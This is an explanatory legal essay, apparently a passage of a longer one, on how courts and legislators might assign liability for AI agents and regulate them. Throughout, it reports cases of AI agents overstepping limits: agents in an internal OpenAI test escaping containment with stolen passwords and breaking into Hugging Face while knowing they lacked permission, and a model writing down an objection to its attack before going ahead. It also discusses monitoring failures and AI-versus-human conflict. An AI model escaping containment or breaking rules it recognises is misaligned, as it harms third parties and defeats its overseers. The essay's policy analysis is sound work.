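Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies this test to a medical tool that favoured White patients over Black patients when selecting people for extra care, and concludes that the tool arguably meets it. She would drop the questions about how common an activity is and whether it suits its location, because they fit AI badly. Software has no obvious location, but the question about common activities helps explain why driving is not in this category, although cars kill people every day. Without that question, courts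 would need another way to keep the rule from covering ordinary uses of AI. Henson limits her proposal to injuries to people, land and personal property, so it may not cover the theft of confidential data.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer may have to pay for all the harm its model does while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose a model that finds software flaws saves the public $100 million, earns its developer $10 million and helps criminals do $20 million of damage. The public is better off with the model, but if the developer had to pay for the damage, it would lose money and might withdraw the model.

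This objection is weaker when a model does something that no user asked for, because society gains little from a malfunction. Even then, Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the basis of liability but make it easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. Hugging Face would then need much less inside information to bring a case against OpenAI. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care.

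### When the company cannot pay

The threat of damages encourages a company to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer can spend 20 on better containment, which would cut the chance of a disaster costing other people 5,000 from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, if the developer can pay the full 5,000, its expected damages fall from 50 to 10. The precaution saves 40 and costs 20, so the developer takes it.

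Now suppose the developer has only 1,000. A disaster would bankrupt it, but it could not lose more than that. The precaution would cut its expected bill from 10 to 2, and because that saving of 8 is less than the precaution costs, the developer skips it. The public still loses an average of 40 more than it would with better containment.

Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. An insurer that had to cover the full 5,000 would charge at least 50 without the precaution and about 10 with it, so the developer would again save 40. This works only if the insurer can check the containment. If it charges every developer the same price, taking the precaution does not lower the premium. Weil wants the requirement to start by the time a company first uses a model internally, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test.

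Weil accepts that some risks are too large to insure, or might produce too many claims at once. He proposes *punitive damages* for these risks, meaning payments on top of the victim's actual loss. A court would award them after a smaller incident, while the company could still pay, and set the amount according to the uninsurable risk the company had taken.

In the example, suppose poor containment also leads to minor escapes, each of which costs other people 50, and that these are always ten times as likely as the disaster. The precaution reduces the chance of a minor escape from 10% to 2%, which saves the developer another 4 in ordinary damages. The developer's total saving is then 12, still less than the cost of the precaution. But a disaster would leave 4,000 unpaid, so the court adds a tenth of that, 400, to the damages for each minor escape. This raises the developer's total saving to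 44, which makes the precaution worth taking.

After seeing only a minor incident, a real court would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been. Weil concedes that the risk may have been small at Hugging Face, where the agents' actions seemed to be aimed only at the test. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so awarding them against a careful company would be a big change in the law.

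Henson would model AI insurance on the nuclear industry's scheme. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, each nuclear operator must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators share the rest, up to a limit. After an especially serious accident, operators also give up their usual defences, and victims only have to prove that the accident caused their losses. A similar scheme for AI would compensate more victims, but a limit on what companies pay would weaken their incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Few companies build the most advanced models, so there would also be few to share the losses.

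According to Ramakrishnan, negligence often gives companies that might go bankrupt a better incentive to take care than strict liability, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway. In the example, the precaution would save the developer with 1,000 its whole expected bill of 10 under a negligence rule, instead of 8 under strict liability. That is still too little to make this developer take the precaution, but a developer with 2,200 would take it under negligence and skip it under strict liability.

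Negligence has a larger advantage over strict liability when a precaution makes a disaster smaller without making it less likely. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost one trillion dollars with the safer release and five trillion with the other. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to sacrifice profit for the safer release. A negligence rule gives it a reason if it expects a court to recognise the safer release as reasonable care.

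### Bills that combine the models

eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has called on policymakers to consider a new legal framework. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York under which someone should be liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would pay, however careful it had been. As in the employee model, a court would still have to compare the system with a human, but the developer could not escape liability by showing that the system had abandoned its assigned task.

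Members of Congress have proposed different standards for when AI developers are liable. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. If OpenAI had been careful and its agents had still escaped, Hugging Face would have had a much better chance of compensation under Trahan's bill.

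## Do AI systems belong in a category of their own?

Each existing legal model fits AI agents in some ways but not others. Unlike an AI developer, a tiger's keeper did not design the tiger. Unlike an employee, an AI agent owes no legal duties. AI agents can also work out their own way of reaching a goal, which products seldom do. Courts and legislators could adapt the closest model or treat AI agents as a new category.

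Putting AI systems in a category of their own could mean giving them separate rules or giving them a new legal status. Motor vehicles are a legal category with their own rules on licences, registration and insurance, but a car is still an object that somebody owns. Recognising companies as legal persons was a bigger change. Few people object to some separate rules for AI, and the dispute is mostly about whether it also needs a new status, somewhere between an object and a person.

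A new status for AI systems is worth having only if their combination of traits makes the existing categories work badly and the new status would work better. Being unusual is not enough to justify one, since the platypus is unusual and ordinary animal law works well for it.

### Humans, wild animals and AI agents

The table compares an adult human, a wild animal such as a tiger, and a current AI agent built on a language model. "Contested" marks points on which experts seriously disagree.

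| Trait | Adult human | Wild animal | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed action | Yes | Yes, though a few philosophers deny that animals have beliefs or desires | Contested: it behaves as if it had goals |
| Grasp of moral and legal rules | Yes | No grasp of law; contested whether some animals act for moral reasons | Contested: it can explain and apply rules, perhaps without understanding them |
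| Response to sanctions | Threats and punishment often work | Learns from pain, but no law can deter it | Contested: retraining changes its behaviour, but threats may make it worse |
| Capacity to suffer | Yes | Yes, at least in mammals | Contested: most experts doubt that present systems can |
| Lasting identity | One body and one life | One body and one life | Contested: it could belong to the model, the character or the whole agent |
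| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Exact and cheap |
| Did someone shape its dispositions? | Partly, through upbringing | Hardly at all | Yes, through training, though not always as the developer intended |

No single trait makes AI agents unique, but nothing else that the law deals with has all of their traits together. An AI agent can choose its own means, write down the rule it is about to break, and run as a thousand copies whose tendencies all come from one developer's training. Ordinary software is just as easy to copy, but it does not plan a break-in. Breeders shape the dispositions of dogs, but a dog cannot read a statute. A company can outlive its founders and feels no pain, but it understands rules only through the people who work for it.

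The two rows with no contested cells, on copying and on who shaped the dispositions, are enough to justify some special rules for developers. A flaw in one copy of a system is probably in all of them, and the developer is usually best placed to fix it. Those rules apply to people and companies, so they don't require a new status for AI systems. The case for a new status depends much more on the contested cells.

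### Who can be wronged, and who can be blamed

Some philosophers think that AI systems could be responsible for what they do even though nobody can wrong them, because a machine might be able to respond to reasons without being able to suffer. By contrast, people can wrong a tiger, because it suffers, but they cannot fairly blame it, because it has no grasp of right and wrong. Unlike a tiger, Claude Mythos 5 could state an objection to its own attack, and it wrote one down before going ahead.

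This could be wrong in two ways. First, the model may have learned when people raise such objections without understanding why the harm matters, and a system that cannot feel guilt may be a poor target for blame. Second, AI systems might be able to suffer after all. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but also that Anthropic calls the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain". In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported finding representations in the model that resemble emotions and influence its behaviour. They cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything.

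An AI system that people could neither wrong nor justifiably blame would be morally much like a hammer, and one that they could both wrong and justifiably blame would be much like a person. Only a system that people could justifiably blame but not wrong would need a different moral category, and even that category might not be new, since some philosophers describe companies this way.

### Neither tools nor full agents

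Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, argues that modern AI systems are neither traditional tools nor full agents. He describes each system by its *agential profile*, the degree to which it has each of eight features: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflection on its own goals, internal coordination, a body, flexibility, learning, and consistency over time.

Crook's example is a video recommendation system that is rewarded in training for keeping people watching. It scores well on goal-directedness and internal coordination, and fairly well on learning and flexibility. It has little autonomy, because it acts only when a user opens the page, and almost no body or capacity for reflection. Crook calls this profile "idiosyncratic" because its shape differs from those of a human, a bacterium and an industrial robot. The scores are his own rough estimates.

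Crook thinks this mixture is dangerous because the features that help people notice an agent are partly separate from those that make it hard to deal with. A runner who meets a growling stray dog can see that it doesn't want her to pass, and she can change her route. A recommender may pursue its goal very effectively, but its users get no such warning because it has no body and never moves by itself. The risk is greatest when a system is *adversarial*, which for Crook means that it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on people acting against their own considered goals. For example, a recommender can keep a viewer watching until two when he meant to go to bed at eleven, without him noticing that it is working against his goals. It can do this without intending any harm to him or even representing what he wanted.

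This is a good account of harm that is neither accidental nor malicious, but it is weaker support for a new legal category because the profile varies so much between systems. The agents of 2026 keep notes, work for long periods and take steps that nobody requested, so they would score higher than the recommender on autonomy and consistency. Chatbots have nearly the opposite problem, because people are too ready to see them as someone. In a survey by the marketing firm Fractl, cited in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, 22% of users said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot, and 16% had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient. A single category would include systems that need different precautions.

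The law professor Ryan Calo raised the legal question in 2015, in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. He noted that robots can do physical harm, that they can behave in ways nobody planned, and that people react to them as if they were alive. Judges usually have to classify something as either a person or an object, and Calo suggested that robots might eventually require a new kind of legal subject between the two. He left open which rights and duties it would have.

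The law has used such halfway positions before. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law denied enslaved people legal personhood but let them trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was liable for the whole of any deal he had ordered, but otherwise he could be liable only up to the value of the fund. The Romans were wrong to deny these people legal personhood, but the arrangement shows that a legal system can let someone do business without giving them rights, and can base the owner's liability on how much he authorised.

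### Can existing law cope?

Mukherjee and Chang agree that AI fits neither of the categories that liability for accidents depends on, a tool under somebody's control and an independent person. But they oppose giving it a new legal status and instead propose a new way of handling evidence. A court would examine what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safety measures it had, then use the findings to judge the people who trained, adapted, deployed and used it.

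In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a team of other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user asked only for something lawful. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court draw a diagram of who and what caused each step, then trace the copying back to the human choices behind it. This method could work well where someone made a bad choice, but if everyone was careful, the diagram would lead back to people who had done nothing wrong.

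*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay from 2024, treats AI systems as tools and holds users responsible for what the systems do, including any crimes the systems commit on their behalf. The exception is a system that goes wildly beyond its job, such as one that is asked to book a flight and plans to kidnap an airline boss's son and demand the tickets as ransom. Courts would work out the details case by case, as they have long done for people who act on behalf of others.

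The essay also questions where to draw the line between a tool and something more. An automated trading program can make millions of dollars in a day, yet nobody proposes a special status for it. Chatbots may seem to need one only because they write like people. That is a fair warning, but a language model can also read the law on market manipulation, which a simple trading program cannot do. A bigger problem for the essay's approach is the exception for agents that go beyond their job, where the framework leaves the courts to decide who should pay. The break-ins of 2026 mattered because the agents had gone beyond theirs.

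### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields protested that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that none of the available models of personhood would fit. A status based on that of human beings would give robots human rights, such as the rights to dignity and fair pay, while one based on that of companies would require people to represent and direct the robot, as they do a company.

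Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a more detailed case against the idea in 2017, in *Of, For, and By the People*. They accepted that legislators could make an AI system a legal person, and could grant the rights and duties of personhood separately. But they thought the moral reasons for doing so were weak and the risk of abuse was serious. As one warning, they cited the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments with its own legal personality. It collapsed in 1985 with enormous debts, and the English courts did not let its creditors recover the money from the member states.

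A company could use an electronic person in much the same way. Suppose it registers an AI agent as a separate person and gives it £1 million, and the agent then does £50 million of damage. If the agent alone is liable, the victims get £1 million between them, and the company that built and profited from the agent keeps the rest of its money.

Companies can already limit their losses by setting up subsidiaries, so this danger is not unique to AI. Legislators could also require the electronic person to carry more insurance, or keep the company liable alongside it. But if the company is liable or an insurer pays, the machine's personhood seems to add little. The European Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

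### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose a legal status for AI systems that carries duties but no rights. They use the term *legal actor* for anything that the law recognises as capable of its own actions and places under duties. The law already gives rights to many people who owe few duties or none, such as young children and patients in comas, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason why it could not also impose duties on something that has no rights.

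O'Keefe and colleagues would include AI agents among those who must obey the law, because a capable agent can read a law, work out whether an action would break it, and act accordingly. After a stabbing, people blame the person who used the knife. But if the knife could tell that somebody was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

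O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the alternative to law-abiding agents, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever this serves the user's interests. It would have no selfish reason to testify against its boss in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be easy to erase. Many otherwise honest customers might also like an agent that breaks a few rules for them, so developers might not choose to make law-abiding ones. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments, where AI agents might carry out unlawful orders that a human official would refuse.

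The agent's duties would take effect through people, who would have to make sure that the agents they built or used were *designed* to obey the law. In the most sensitive settings, they might have to demonstrate this before deployment. Nobody would fine or imprison the agent itself. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules against injuring others. They would not require perfect obedience to every law, and would let agents take some legal risks, as people do.

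Many of these laws require a mental state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with this requirement, without choosing between them. A court could treat an agent as knowing any information someone had given it, or use its written reasoning as evidence of what it intended. Legislators could also write parallel AI offences that don't require a mental state. A parallel fraud offence, for instance, might cover an agent that made a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm. An asterisk would distinguish the offence from the human crime.

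This proposal could fix the main problem with the employee model, which is that an AI agent has no duties to breach. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been under a duty not to enter other people's computers, OpenAI could have been liable when they breached it, provided that the law also extended vicarious liability to AI.

Those agents also show how hard the design requirement would be to meet. Many recognised that they had no permission and attacked anyway. Understanding a rule made them suitable candidates for a duty on O'Keefe and colleagues' account, but it did not make them follow the rule. One could also object that if only humans answer for breaches of the duty, it is a roundabout way of regulating humans, and legislators could simply forbid developers to release agents that behave like criminals. But legislators would still need a list of what counts as behaving like a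 criminal, and existing law is the most complete list available.

### Private rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving some future AI systems rights as well as duties, in order to protect humans. Advanced systems with goals of their own would be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them, as companies can. Salib and Goldstein would not start with the right to vote or with protection from cruelty.

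They begin with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Suppose humans and a powerful AI system want different things, and each can either leave the other alone or try to disable it. Using invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (1 instead of 0) or not (5 instead of 3).

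Now suppose the two sides can trade, and each expects to gain another 4 from trade over the years. Peace is now worth 7 to each, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But the AI system has reason to expect the extra 4 only if it can keep what it earns and enforce its bargains. Otherwise, humans could take its work and refuse to pay. A ban on cruelty to AI would not change the calculation in the same way, because it creates nothing to trade.

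Trade makes peace stable in this example but does not guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. The argument also requires humans to have something that the system wants to buy, which may stop being true as AI becomes more capable. And it concerns systems with lasting goals of their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wanted to pass a test, and it is not obvious that they would have had any use for money.

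AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that if AI systems owned property, courts would have something to take away. A judge could fine an AI system or bar it from using computing power, and this might influence a system that needed resources for its goals, whether or not it could feel fear. Fines influence companies, which feel nothing, but the article acknowledges that they do so through people who fear lawsuits, prison or angry shareholders. Hardly anyone has studied how an AI system would respond to such penalties.

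Giving AI systems rights could also be dangerous. A capable system might use property and contracts to build up wealth and power at everyone else's expense. Because AI systems are easy to copy, a company could create a million digital persons in an afternoon, and if they had the vote, they could outnumber human voters. AI Frontiers therefore distinguishes full political citizenship from a narrow status that makes a system liable for harm, and argues that today's language models probably should not have legal personhood at all.

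### US state laws against AI personhood

Four US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. By September 2026, legislators had introduced bills to rule it out in twelve states, according to AI Frontiers.

Idaho's law came before ChatGPT and was aimed mostly at campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, though it also lists AI. Tennessee's is specifically about machines. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, it became law in April 2026, and "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

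Other states had not followed by early December 2026:

- **Oklahoma:** The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).
- **Missouri:** The Senate passed a bill on AI on 6 May, and a House committee voted against it six days later, as FastDemocracy records. An earlier version, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, contained an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act".
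- **Ohio:** House Bill 469 would prevent AI systems from owning property, running companies or marrying. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the committee that handles AI bills, but he said that none of them was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators have until mid-December.

Some sponsors have religious reasons. Claggett has appealed to the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. Others want to stop companies from blaming their software. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that a company should not be able to shift the blame for a car crash to its self-driving system.

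A ban on AI personhood does less to settle who is to blame than Maynard hopes. AI systems have no legal personality now, and companies still argue that nobody at the company was at fault. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* similarly argues that such a ban does not clarify companies' liability and might discourage legislators from working out who should pay. Ohio's bill would go beyond a ban by making an AI system's human owners or developers responsible for the harm it causes. California's AB 316 limits the "AI did it" defence without any rule on personhood.

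The enacted laws mainly stop judges from deciding on their own initiative to recognise AI systems as persons. The laws may leave a loophole, because according to AI Frontiers they do not address whether AI agents could run a company that is itself a legal person.

The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. Ohio's bill would declare that no AI system has consciousness, and the definition of AI quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469* explicitly includes artificial superintelligence. The article suggests making such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring a review if a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed. A legislature can repeal a statute at any time, but an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the question.

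The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court because the law covers animals as well as AI. The case was still pending in June 2026. The group argues that the legislature violated the separation of powers by dictating what courts may recognise as a person. It also says that the law stops courts from recognising that the entities it lists have legal *duties*. If that is right, the law could obstruct O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal too, even though their AI agents would have no rights.

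## Which rules could prevent such harm in advance?

Whatever an AI system's legal status, courts award damages and impose punishment only after it has hurt somebody. The threat of either makes some companies more careful, but a company that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. Legislators can also act before anyone is hurt. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, contrasts bans, which aim to prevent a harm, with *risk regulation*, which aims to reduce a technology's dangers while keeping its benefits. Most AI laws are risk regulation. Kaminski thinks this suits AI in some respects, because one system can harm many people at once and victims may struggle to prove what caused their injuries. But regulating risk also means assuming that people should be using the technology at all.

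The choice of precautions depends partly on what an AI system resembles. Someone who sees it as a dangerous animal will want a licensing requirement and a strong cage. If it is more like an employee, other people need to know whom it works for and what it may do on that person's behalf. If it is more like a product, it needs safety standards, tests and a recall procedure.

### Licensing a tiger

In Britain, keeping a tiger at home without a licence is a crime even if the tiger never leaves its cage. Parliament passed the *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976* because the public was worried about people keeping big cats as pets, according to Ashford Borough Council's *Wild Animals And Zoos*.

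The owner applies to the local council for a licence, stating the species, the number of animals and the address. A vet authorised by the council inspects the premises and writes a report. The council may grant a licence only if it is satisfied that the applicant is suitable, that the animal will not escape and that the licence is not against the public interest. In the licence, the council must specify who may keep the animal and where, and require insurance against any damage the animal does. An applicant who is refused can appeal to a magistrates' court. If someone keeps an animal without a licence, the council can seize it and destroy it without paying compensation.

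The council needs to know only what tigers can do and whether this cage will hold one, not what the tiger wants.

A similar licence for the most capable AI models could specify the computers on which a developer may run a model, and require an inspector to test the containment first. Such a licence might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An inspector might have missed the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape, but would surely have asked why some of the usual monitoring was off.

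The comparison is weaker in other ways. The Act can list species because tigers are much alike, but a developer may discover what a new model can do only by running it. A licence that covers one animal in one place also makes little sense for a model, which people can copy. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the adjustable numbers that produce its behaviour. Everyone who downloaded a published model would be a new keeper, and no council could inspect them all, so a licensing rule would have to apply before publication.

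### Government access before release

The United States has no such licence for AI. The nearest thing is President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. It differs from the British Act in almost every respect:

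| | Dangerous Wild Animals Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Species on a public list | Models whose hacking ability passes a threshold set through a classified process |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What officials examine | The premises, before the council grants a licence | The model, for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners" |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Not required |
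| Power to refuse | Yes, with a right of appeal | None, since the order disclaims any licensing requirement |

The British vet inspects the enclosure where an animal is kept, while American officials review the AI model itself, and only when its developer is about to release it. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a review timed to a model's release could have come too late. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps, such as developers declining to take part or a review being too short to find the danger.

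In practice, the government has used more power than the order gives it. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 returned worldwide only after nineteen days. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after seeing this happen to a competitor, a company can hardly treat the government's next request as voluntary.

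Developers also cannot easily find out what the rules are. The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered. Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend than keeping the rules secret, because developers who had seen the tests could train their models to pass them.

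The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, worries that a president could use this power to hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or to give one political party early access. These abuses are hypothetical, but they would be hard to detect in a secret, informal system. A formal licence would restrict developers more on paper, but they could challenge a refusal more easily because, like a tiger's owner, they could read the conditions and go to court.

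Free speech protections may also limit what the government can do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

Anthropic has proposed letting a judge make the final decision on whether to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These requirements would prevent most abuses of the power to suspend models, but the threshold is very high. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall below it, since even Hugging Face's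 demand to OpenAI included only $100 million worth of computing power. The draft would also override some state laws.

### Whom does the agent work for?

People take different precautions with a stranger who acts for somebody else. A bank asks callers to prove who they are, and a company tells its bank which managers may approve large payments.

An AI agent could carry a digital credential that other computers can check, showing who runs it, which model it uses and whom to contact if it misbehaves. In ordinary business, a shop harassed by a rival's agent would then know whom to call. A credential would do less to stop a break-in, because an agent using stolen passwords, as OpenAI's agents did, has no reason to show its own. Number plates have the same weakness, since a getaway driver can remove them, but a car without plates at least attracts attention.

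Requiring the companies that host models to keep records of what each agent did might be a more reliable way to trace an agent. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. The records would also reveal a lot about what honest customers use their agents for, so legislators would have to limit who could see them.

Limits on authority are probably more useful than identification, if they do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they had no permission, so telling an agent what it may do is not enough. The factory agent should never have had access to the safety system's controls, and the operator of MJ Rathbun could have blocked it from posting without approval. An agent would save people little time if they had to approve every step, so it makes more sense to require approval only for steps that are hard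 to undo, such as publishing an accusation or deleting a database.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to obey the law. This would add a safeguard inside the agent, which could matter most when the agent tries something nobody anticipated.

### Standards, tests and recalls

Car makers have to meet safety standards and recall cars with faulty brakes. Recalling an AI model can be much quicker, unless people have already downloaded it. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users in an evening.

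A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to slow down or shut off their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. But a switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face before anyone at OpenAI stopped them, so better monitoring would have helped more than a better switch.

A safety standard could also limit how often a model may do serious harm in a simulated exercise. In Anthropic's exercise, even the newer models did so in roughly 30% of runs. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a brake test, but a model could solve the exercise only by breaking the rules, which customers' tasks don't normally require. Regulators would have to decide how much incentive to break the rules a fair test should give a model.

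The European Union's AI Act relies mostly on product rules of this kind. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and requires developers to manage the risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The Act also generally exempts testing that takes place before a system reaches the market, so these duties would do little about accidents like OpenAI's.

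### Objective or effect

Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and two of them, both in Article 5, apply whether or not a machine intended anything. The first prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second prohibits systems that distort behaviour by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

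Suppose a company designs a chatbot to tell lonely teenagers that their friends don't care about them, so that they will keep paying to talk to it. Here manipulation is the objective. Now suppose nobody at the company wanted this, but the chatbot learned to say the same thing because training rewarded long conversations. The effect is the same, and a regulator could act without proving that the company or the chatbot meant to hurt anyone. The regulator could also act before any teenager is harmed, if significant harm is reasonably likely.

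The bans have limits. A company might argue that a habit its chatbot picked up in training is not "purposefully" manipulative, though the ban on exploiting vulnerable people does not use that word. The bans also apply only to significant harm, which a viewer whose video recommender keeps him up until two has probably not suffered. Both concern the distortion of people's behaviour, so they do not cover an agent that breaks into a server without manipulating anyone.

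### The White House Accord

The American companies have agreed to some precautions, but no law requires them to keep that agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The controls should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. "Unintended" presumably means unintended by the company, so the controls should also cover a break-in that an agent planned.

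The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce their plans for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

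The voluntary AI safety accord that Trump signed with six tech companies sets no consequences for a company that breaks it, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, quoted in the article, complains that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Each AI company will hire its own auditor, whereas the vet who inspects a tiger's cage works on the council's authority. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would at least have to register with the government and report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

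The accord may still have some effect. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration had previously been suspicious of outside evaluators. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A public promise can also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026), and it might also investigate a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them.

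### Crimes of endangerment

A driver who races past a school at ninety miles an hour commits a crime even if no one is hurt. The *Model Penal Code* has a general offence of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. An *endangerment offence* for AI would punish a developer or operator for recklessly running a dangerous system, whether or not it caused harm. Florida's proposal, by contrast, would apply only after an AI product had participated in a crime.

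Prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, but not what the machine intended or that any human wanted the harm. But an offence limited to releasing a system, as in some proposals, would not cover internal tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and one limited to danger to life, like the *Model Penal Code*'s, would not cover the theft of confidential data.

Recklessness could also be hard to prove against a company that, like Anthropic, did not realise its tests were unsafe. The offence might discourage companies from testing their models for dangers, since prosecutors would have to prove that the developer was aware of the risk.

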